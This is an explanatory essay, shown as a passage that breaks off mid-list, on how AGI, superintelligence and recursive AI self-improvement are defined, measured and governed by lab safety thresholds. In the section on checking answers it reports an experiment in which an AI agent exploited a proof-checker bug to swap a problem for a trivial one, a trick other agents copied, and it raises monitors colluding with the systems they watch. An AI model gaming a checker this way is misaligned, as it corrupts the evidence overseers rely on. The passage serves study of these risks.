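J. E. Aguilera Briones, a business researcher in Mexico, tested how much the verdict depends on the definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, judges one claim under five families of definitions, plus the view that AGI has no single proper definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed it from arguments that were common between 2023 and 2025, rather than quoting a particular person.

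| Definition of AGI | Verdict on the claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a chosen set of tasks | Can pass | Passes if the tasks are broad enough and the results hold up |
| The levels of Morris and colleagues | Fails | The chatbots they rated were only Emerging |
| Human cognitive abilities (the AGI score) | Fails | Serious gaps, especially in long-term memory |
| Learning efficiency | Fails | The best competition entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 |
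| Economic output | Undecided | Needs evidence that AI can replace labour broadly |
| No single definition | No verdict | Rejects the yes-or-no question |

Much of the claim's appeal comes from the phrase "well-educated adult", which sounds like a demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they require a system to match this adult across the whole range of abilities, whereas the claim covers only tasks where AI does well.

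Aguilera Briones also rated how well each definition would serve as a public standard. The definition that can certify the claim did worst, with low marks on four of five criteria, because it doesn't specify which people or tasks to use and lets claimants change the tasks afterwards. The charter's definition got middling marks on all five. These ratings assume the purpose is to settle public claims. Someone who wanted an early warning of danger might prefer a looser definition and accept some false alarms.

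A supporter of the claim could answer that the stricter definitions set the threshold in the wrong place. If a system can do most of the paid work an educated adult does, it may seem unreasonable to deny that it is AGI because of its memory or its performance on odd puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, one that its supporters ought to make openly.

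The comparison is a demonstration by one person, who chose and grouped the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring. A second grouping gave a similar split, but the same person made it. Independent raters might disagree about individual marks. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025, and the verdict on learning efficiency is outdated because the winning score on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year. The finding that the definitions disagree is more reliable than any individual verdict, since it follows mostly from what each definition measures.

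### Has AGI already arrived?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that language models already qualified as AGI because they could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas still holds this view and regards the level of intelligence as a separate question from generality. Morris and colleagues disagree. They don't think a model's breadth is enough if it attempts every kind of problem but can't reliably solve them.

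Around the start of 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, because the model still couldn't do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit. Cotra attributed this to weaknesses in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and doubted that better software around the model would be enough to fix them. The vending machine example alone doesn't refute Ball, since OpenAI's definition requires "most" work, not all. Cotra thinks the argument over the label matters little and tries to avoid the term.

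Brockman's claim about Astra is less clear. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) connects it to the charter's definition, but Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When asked if this was an official declaration by the company, he replied that OpenAI's contracts no longer depended on the term, which was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said more bluntly that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test. Both run companies that stand to gain if people believe them, so a stated test is more important, though their claims could still be true.

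The published evidence doesn't settle whether Astra meets the charter's standard. OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks (EconoTimes, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*). It did report 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of AI agents. These scores are substantial, but without human scores on the same tasks, they can't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

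In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus accepts that the model is a real advance and welcomes its use of explicit rules to represent new environments, but his main question is how robust this ability is. Models tend to do best where answers are easy to check, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing Goertzel couldn't do alone, only faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a weaker objection to calling Astra AGI than it sounds, because many definitions require only human-level ability. A long list of things that Goertzel can do and Astra can't would count against it.

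Some of the most striking evidence from that month comes from a system other than Astra. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, for fluids acted on by an outside force. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several.

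Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that a system's ability to do at least eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The list has the same weakness as any other selection of tasks, but Marcus and Brundage did commit to a pass mark.

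## Deciding what counts as superintelligence

A threshold for superintelligence is harder to choose than one for AGI. A superintelligent system is supposed to be far better than people, so someone has to decide how much better, and whether to compare it with individuals or whole organisations.

### Better than any person, or any organisation

Hendrycks and colleagues took their definition almost word for word from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It requires a system to be far better than humans in virtually all domains, but doesn't specify which humans. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* was more specific, requiring the system to far outdo "the best human brains in practically every field", including creative science, wisdom and dealing with other people. Like Good's definition, this compares the system with individuals.

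Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, which Genewein and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in November, compares the system with organisations. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence reliably does better than this group on virtually any task, and takes perhaps a tenth of the time. The paper limits the group to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable. Without that limit, the group could in principle build a superintelligence and give it the problem, so no system could ever count as superhuman.

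Suppose a system is far better than the best living engineers, lawyers, novelists and negotiators, and the best people in nearly every other field, but only one copy can run at a time, at a hundred times the speed of an expert. It easily meets Bostrom's standard. But a job that would take 20,000 experts ten years, such as designing an airliner along with its engines and factories, is 200,000 years of expert work and would take the system 2,000 years. It therefore fails the DeepMind standard unless its better ideas make most of that work unnecessary.

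Whether a group of AIs counts as superintelligent can depend on whether we judge the copies together or separately. A hundred thousand copies of an expert-level AI might together outperform a large company, even if no single copy outperforms a good professional. Genewein and colleagues would judge the copies together, since they allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. A single copy tested against Bostrom's older definition would fail.

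Genewein and colleagues also considered a standard that could be much higher, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves its results. They rejected it partly because it suggests that people would have nothing left to do, although someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people want. They concede that a system that matches experts in a broad range of fields without surpassing them in any would arguably be a kind of superintelligence, but they place it between their definitions of AGI and superintelligence.

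### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One of these, speed superintelligence, can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* (Chen, 2023) quotes Bostrom's example of a brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, which could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon if it ran at 10,000 times normal speed.

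A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Bostrom sets a higher bar for this form than the general definition suggests. *Collective superintelligence* quotes him as requiring that the group's performance across many very general domains vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system". Companies and research fields are presumably such systems, so this bar is close to DeepMind's. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* similarly notes that Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than any existing human group, although corporations come closer to this form than to the other two.

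A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. It can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

The first two forms are easy to confuse because both get more work done. Katja Grace's reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, distinguishes them with the example of searching for a fact on the internet. Someone who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. A collective needs work that it can divide, and it loses time to communication. Grace suspects that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable group could, if it tried varied approaches one after another.

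The quality form is the hardest to test because people may not be able to follow the answers of a system that is qualitatively smarter than they are. They can usually follow a fast system's answers, since they could in principle have produced those answers themselves, given enough time.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

All of these definitions depend on a comparison with people. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

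$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a maze or a simulated laboratory.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
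- *V* is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- ϒ (upsilon) is the agent's score, its universal intelligence.

The term 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

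The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher, because almost every environment has some pattern it can use. That agent also scores higher than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. Planning further ahead also raises an agent's score. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two moves, climbing earns about five times as much as resting, but an agent that considers only its next reward never deliberately climbs.

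AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has by definition the highest possible score on the scale. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

Nobody can compute the score, because finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run forever, and no general method can distinguish a program that will never finish from one that is slow. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating it by generating random programs, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness attempted an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), but they acknowledge that building a practical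 test this way isn't straightforward.

A deeper problem is that the ordering of agents depends on the choice of reference machine, because the same program can be short on one machine and long on another. In 2007 Legg and Hutter accepted that changing the machine could change the ranking, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the effect can be extreme. They choose a machine on which one environment has such a short description that it gets nearly all the weight. This environment punishes AIXI's first move forever and rewards every other first move forever, so AIXI scores close to zero. On another machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure "entirely subjective". The machines in their proofs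 are contrived, but nobody has found an agreed way to pick a natural one.

Critics also object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest almost completely determine the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

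*From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-wrote with Genewein and others, uses the measure as the basis for a continuum. AIXI, which the paper calls Universal AI, is at the far end. AGI and superintelligence lie below it with a large gap between them, and Genewein and colleagues see no need to give either a number. Known algorithms that approximate AIXI are impractical, but they come closer to it with more computing power, so in theory intelligence can keep rising well past the human level.

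This is a reasonable argument that superintelligence is possible, but it doesn't help us decide whether a particular system is superintelligent, because we can't even place humans on the scale. Legg and Hutter thought humans might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

### Would many cheap copies be enough?

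Computing costs are a more practical way to think about the gap. *From AGI to ASI* considers what happens if the compute cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold a year. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost $1 billion divided by 4<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The last column shows the inverse calculation.

| Years from now | Cost of the workload | How many of them $1 billion buys |
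|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 |
| 3 | $15.6 million | 64 |
| 6 | $244,000 | 4,096 |
| 10 | $954 | about 1 million |

If costs keep falling at the same rate, a company that can barely afford a year of work from one human-level AI today could afford a million years of such work in ten years. It could afford the 200,000 years of expert work in the airliner example in about nine. Costs may not keep falling at that rate for a decade, but growth could also be faster, since companies keep spending more on computing. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AI copies could grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would become more than 15 million in three years.

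Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Unlike people in a human organisation, these systems could share memories directly, and an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management.

However, their AGI is only as able as a median person at most cognitive tasks, and they measure superintelligence against a group of experts. A million people of average ability wouldn't outperform 20,000 physicists at physics. The copies would have to become experts first, though only one would need to learn each specialty, because the others could then copy what it had learned.

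Even expert copies might add less than one would expect from their number. Salvaggio's worry that near-identical copies lack variety applies here, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question. In today's groups of AI agents, the gains often come from working in parallel. Adding more researchers may also bring diminishing returns. In the discussion below Grace's guide, one commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. These figures come from the commenter's own analysis, which wasn't online. Others replied that earlier scientists had solved the easier problems first. Either explanation would weaken the case for a plan that relies on copies.

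Cheap copies would therefore probably be enough for work that divides into parts and has easily checked answers, such as searching for software bugs. It is much less clear that they would be enough for virtually all domains.

### Mathematics and ordinary work in late 2026

The best evidence that AI has passed either bar in any field comes from mathematics. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations settled a problem that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. It shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", producing infinite speeds. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If each agent did as much in an hour as a mathematician, that would equal roughly 440 years of one mathematician's work, far less working time than DeepMind's hypothetical group of experts would have.

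The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit, saying that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up without any outside force, which they found with heavy use of AI (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, 2026). So people may still contribute even in the field where AI is strongest.

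The results go well beyond one problem. *From AGI to ASI* also cites an algorithm from Anthropic's Claude that solves 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, much faster than many computer scientists had thought possible. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when no single year had more than four.

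AI does much worse at some ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

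Epoch AI is one small organisation, and its tasks don't represent all work. But a system fails the "virtually all domains" test if there are a fair number of domains where it isn't far better than people, and here the models were worse than ordinary employees. *From AGI to ASI* also lists weaknesses in learning over long periods, handling very long documents and planning robustly. Under either definition, being brilliant at mathematics can't make up for these weaknesses, just as AlphaGo's skill at Go didn't make it a superintelligence.

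Success in mathematics is also weaker evidence of ability in other fields than it might seem. A computer can check a proof, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work. A computer can't check in the same way whether a research question is good or a business decision is wise. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI has produced new theorems mostly by exploring ideas that people had already set up. They cite a harder test from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity.

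No publicly known system meets either bar. In parts of mathematics, though, AI may already have passed the organisational one, because it has solved some problems that research communities had worked on for decades without success.

### Checking answers that no person can check

No one will hire 20,000 experts for ten years to compare them with an AI. Famous open problems are a good substitute because experts have already tried to solve them. But a solution may be too long or too strange for anyone to follow, so we need other ways to check whether it is correct.

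A proof checker such as Lean tests whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A mathematician who can't follow the proof can still trust it, as long as the checker works and the formal statement is the one people wanted proved. *From AGI to ASI* describes an experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues (2026) had a group of AI agents prove harder and harder conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. AI monitors might therefore help to catch cheating, though they would need safeguards against colluding with the systems they watch.

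Some other answers are easy to check even when nobody understands how the system found them. People can't judge most of a top chess engine's moves, but they can count its wins against other engines. Anyone can test a data-compression program by measuring the compressed file and confirming that it unpacks correctly, which is one reason Genewein and colleagues suggest compression as a test of general intelligence. Engineers can build a proposed battery and measure it, and doctors can run a trial of a proposed drug. These last two checks can go no faster than the physical processes involved, however fast the system thinks.

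People can break a long plan or argument into pieces small enough to check, perhaps with help from weaker AI systems they already trust. This works only if people can also check that the pieces fit together.

These methods don't cover every domain. If an AI recommends a new pension system or a strategy for a peace negotiation, there may be no proof to check or quick experiment to run, and we may not know for decades whether the advice was good. Even then, we wouldn't know what would have happened under the experts' plan. An examiner can look at the AI's record on similar questions with known outcomes, but a judgment that it is superhuman in these domains will be much less certain than one about mathematics.

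## Deciding when AI development has become recursive

Recursive AI is in one respect easier to check than advice on pensions or peace talks, because it produces another AI system, which people can test. It is harder to establish how much of the work people did. In late November 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said that recursive self-improvement was running inside Google, since earlier models had helped to design, develop and test the latest Gemini models. Company statistics in 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) suggest something more modest. By September, AI was the main author of 91.3% of Google DeepMind's code changes, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were "fully autonomous".

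Even that phrase is looser than it sounds, because it covers any request for which people gave up to two rounds of instructions. Code is also only one part of making an AI system.

### The stages of AI development

Hendrycks and colleagues require recursive AI to conduct the "entire" research and development lifecycle, but the lifecycle has no official list of stages. This is a workable one:

| Stage | When AI assists | Without human input |
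|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Researchers set the goal and AI suggests experiments | AI decides what to work on and when to give up |
| Data | People choose the sources and AI filters or adds to them | AI finds or makes the data and judges its quality |
| Algorithms | AI tries variations on a method that people chose | AI invents methods and picks among them |
| Code | Engineers give instructions and review the changes | AI writes, tests and merges the code |
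| Training runs | People launch a run and AI watches for faults | AI plans, launches, repairs and stops runs within a budget |
| Evaluation | People choose the tests and AI runs them | AI decides what counts as better and whether the new system is |
| Deployment | People decide where to use the new system | AI puts the new system to work on the next round |

Deployment here can be purely internal. Chip design is a borderline case, but it seems reasonable to leave it out, because a company that buys all its chips from Nvidia still does its own AI research. An AI that also designed better chips would have a second way to speed up its own development.

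Progress is uneven across the stages. Scribner (2026) reports in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* that an OpenAI employee said the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models. People still direct the experiments that the AI systems run, so automation is much further along in the training row of the table than in the first row.

Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, divide the necessary skills into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth trying. The evidence on taste is mixed. In one Anthropic project, models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety for five to seven days. They improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Yet the agents that tackled the questions behind unpublished NeurIPS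 papers did badly at choosing hypotheses and abandoning failed approaches. One likely reason is that Anthropic's models had a set problem and a score to raise, which removes much of the need for taste.

### Assistance, supervised leadership and a closed loop

An AI assists when people decide each step and check the result. It leads under supervision when it plans and carries out a whole project, but people choose the project and judge the result. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts 26% of its AI research and development in this middle category. In a closed loop, the AI also chooses the projects, judges the results and sets the improved system to work on the next round.

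虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) describes a finer scale, meant for regulators. Its five levels are (1) ordinary research help, (2) automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal, (3) AI that proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure, (4) AI that carries out most of the research process, and (5) full recursive self-improvement. The distinction between the second and third levels is the most useful part of the scale, because a second-level system can run for weeks without help and still depend on people to set its goal.

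The amount of work people do in AI development doesn't by itself determine how strongly each system's gains feed into the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses "closure" for the share of the possible gain that survives the whole development process and reaches the next system. A laboratory with many people can have high closure if they evaluate and adopt AI's contributions quickly, while a fully autonomous laboratory can have low closure if most of its ideas fail evaluation or never reach the next model. The first might be improving much faster, even though only the second could be recursive AI in the strict sense.

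### Approval, computing power and successors

Suppose AI does everything and a person only clicks "approve" before each training run. Whether this counts as human input depends on what the click contributes. If the reviewer often rejects plans because they are unpromising, human judgment is still steering the research. If the reviewer has approved a thousand plans in a row, the research would probably have gone the same way without the reviewer. A safety veto is different, since it may stop a system from doing research it is able to do. The strict definition concerns what a system can do, so a laboratory could have recursive AI and still require a signature for every run. A laboratory can tell these cases apart by recording each rejection and the reason for it.

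A rule on recursive AI may reasonably be stricter than the definition. In 2024 a group of scientists that included Turing Award winners proposed banning AI from improving itself or other AI without explicit human "approval and assistance". Under that wording, approval alone isn't enough.

A person who only supplies computing power isn't doing research, any more than a university's electricity company is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise counts self-improvement as autonomous even if it depends on human infrastructure and resources. This only holds if the supplier provides a general budget. Someone who gives one project 10,000 chips and another none is doing part of the research by choosing which questions to pursue.

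A system that builds a better successor but leaves itself unchanged counts as recursive under several definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues require only that the work lead to more advanced AI systems, and Ginns and colleagues include changes to a system "or its successor". Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes the whole process as one AI creating a better one, which then does the same. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls building a successor the "easy" kind and reserves "hard" for an AI that modifies itself, which its author suspects may be impossible with neural networks.

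The hard kind also carries a danger of misalignment, since a system that rewrites part of itself can change its goals by accident, just as it can make a mistake in building something new. The post claims there is no such danger because the AI creates no successor whose goals might differ from its own. But the two kinds are hard to separate in practice. If a model plans a training run that starts from a copy of its own weights, the result is both a modified version of the model and its successor.

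### Routine development and the missing "self"

Software companies have long used their own tools to build better tools, so some test has to separate recursion from ordinary AI development. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, addresses this problem and asks which configurations of people and AI call for stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system improving its architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and then using the improved version to make further improvements.

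The second part matters most. If Claude writes a better billing page for Anthropic's website, that doesn't make the next Claude better at AI research. But if Claude finds a more efficient way to train models, and a model trained that way finds a further improvement, the loop has completed once. One completed loop isn't enough evidence, because the first gain may have been luck. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a change to one component needn't improve a system's general research ability, and that growing AI participation doesn't by itself show a sustained process.

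This is a test for recursive self-improvement, but recursive AI also has to work without people. The Institute for Security and Technology does not expect a single breakthrough moment, and it reports that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. The question is easy to answer, at least as an objection to the definitions, because the strict definition does not require a self. It requires the whole arrangement of models, software and evaluators to improve. A university department can similarly get better at research without being a self.

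An automatic improvement loop needs a signal to replace human judgment of what is better, and the loop is only as good as that signal. In code and mathematics, computers can provide the signal by checking answers, and training on it accounts for much of the recent progress in both. Salvaggio's stronger argument is that models can't yet produce signals of the same quality for every layer of their own development. This is a reason to examine the evaluation stage most closely, because a loop without people lacks their judgment of what matters.

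### Systems that close part of the loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how much AI can achieve with a good signal. A Gemini model writes candidate algorithms, a program scores them, and an evolutionary search keeps the best ones as starting points for the next batch. Google has used it on data-centre scheduling, chip design and AI training, including the training of Gemini, so the model helped to improve its successors. Google DeepMind put the saving in Gemini's training time at about 1%. People chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs, which puts AlphaEvolve on the second of 虎嗅网's five levels.

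OpenAI said that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, played an important part in the model's own creation, including by monitoring and debugging its training. This is close to literal self-improvement, but OpenAI's engineers were using the early versions as tools on a model they had already decided to build.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) notes that many such systems fall short because they make their products more efficient, for example by cutting the cost of training or running a model, without making their research process more efficient. An agent that makes a model 10% cheaper to run hasn't necessarily become better at finding the next saving. For development to be recursive, the agent has to improve at research itself. Some recent agents do modify themselves, with promising results in coding and other areas, but it's unclear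 how well this works for research on leading models.

### When progress feeds on itself

Even a loop with no people in it might produce only slow progress. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on how much each improvement helps with the next.

Let *R* be all the AI research done so far, and let *S* be the level of the software, measured by how much research it can do per year on a fixed stock of chips. A simple model of the loop is:

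$$S = R^{\,r}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} \propto S$$

The first part means research improves the software. Each time total research doubles, the software level doubles *r* times. The second part means better software does research faster, which assumes AI does all the research.

At *r* = 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling of the software takes about 2.7 times as much research as the doubling before. The software is working twice as fast by then, so the doubling takes 2.7 ÷ 2, or about 1.35, times as long. At *r* = 1.3, each doubling takes only 1.7 times as much research as the last, and so about 0.85 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next few take:

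| Doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Third | 22 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Fourth | 29 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Fifth | 39 months | 12 months | 6 months |

After ten years, the software is about 33 times better at *r* = 0.7 and 1,024 times better at *r* = 1. At *r* = 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 6.8 years. *From AGI to ASI* calls this pattern hyperbolic growth and expects physical limits to bend it into an S-shaped curve well before it becomes infinite, though nobody knows where the bend would come.

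Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI used a slightly more general model with the same tipping point. They got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a median of 1.2, which makes a runaway only somewhat more likely than not. These figures come from a period when people did the research and their computing power kept growing, so gains attributed to researchers may have come partly from having more chips.

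### Slow experiments and harder ideas

More chips matter because AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. 凤凰网 compares this to a video game in which a player takes five seconds to perform a combination of moves, then has to wait five more before using it again. Even if the player could perform the moves instantly, the whole cycle would be only twice as fast. Large training runs take months, and new data centres and chip supplies can take years, so even AI that thinks instantly would have to wait for them.

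In the model above, this weakens the link between better software and faster research. At *r* = 1.3, each doubling needs 1.7 times as much research as the last, so the pace of research must rise by at least 70% with every doubling to keep growth from slowing. If slow experiments limit the rise to 60%, growth slows even though *r* is above 1.

Better algorithms remove at most part of the bottleneck. They reduce the compute that experiments need, and *From AGI to ASI* estimates that algorithms have been getting about three times more efficient each year, which has much the same effect as having three times as many chips. A laboratory could use such a gain to run more experiments, and it could also learn to get more from small ones. But some results appear only in very large training runs, which still take a long time.

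A second objection to a runaway is that ideas get harder to find, but the model already includes this effect. 凤凰网 cites work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones and others on Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over four decades, research effort therefore doubled a little over four times while chips doubled about 20 times, which would put *r* for chips at around 5. If chips had been able to do the research, the benefit of better chips would have far outweighed the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

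*r* may be lower for software, and it can also fall as researchers use up the easier improvements. A loop could therefore start with *r* at 1.3, accelerate for a few doublings and then slow down. Fist and Khan think automation might only keep AI progress at its current rate, though they consider a dramatic acceleration more likely the closer companies get to automating everything.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

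Two leading developers have their own thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one threshold for acceleration and one for automation.

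| Threshold | What has to happen | Could people still be doing research? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading indicator) | A superhuman research-scientist agent exists | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging indicator) | A generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Yes |
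| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Perhaps, in deciding what the teams work on |
| Recursive AI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | AI conducts the entire lifecycle and produces markedly more advanced AI | No |

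OpenAI describes its Critical level as "fully automated AI R&D", but a model can reach it by meeting either of two indicators, and the lagging one measures speed. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3 in just four weeks. A laboratory where people and AI together kept up that pace would reach the Critical level without having recursive AI, while a fully automated laboratory that was short of chips might have recursive AI but never reach that pace. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which is well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's indicator.

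The leading indicator could give an earlier warning, but it's vague. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, points out that models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks, and that OpenAI provides no criterion for distinguishing this from a superhuman research scientist. Google DeepMind's automation threshold is more concrete, since an examiner could in principle try to replace each team with AI in turn. It is also the company threshold closest to the strict definition, but it doesn't cover setting priorities across teams or require the automated teams to produce markedly better AI.

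In November 2026 OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level, the first model at that level that it has released to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company for admitting this but doubts that its extra monitoring would be enough if it mattered most. High requires stronger security controls, while Critical would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, so it matters a great deal who decides whether a model has reached Critical. Outside organisations helped test GPT-5.5, an earlier model, for biological and cyber risks, but according to the forum post none evaluated self-improvement.

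## Measuring how much of AI research is done by AI

Anthropic has let an outside organisation, METR, look much more closely at self-improvement. In 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data to work out how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic also has a numerical threshold, so its case shows what happens when people try to apply one.

### A threshold for doubled progress

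Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary safety policy, took effect on July 8. Its threshold for AI research has two parts, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, restates roughly as follows:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
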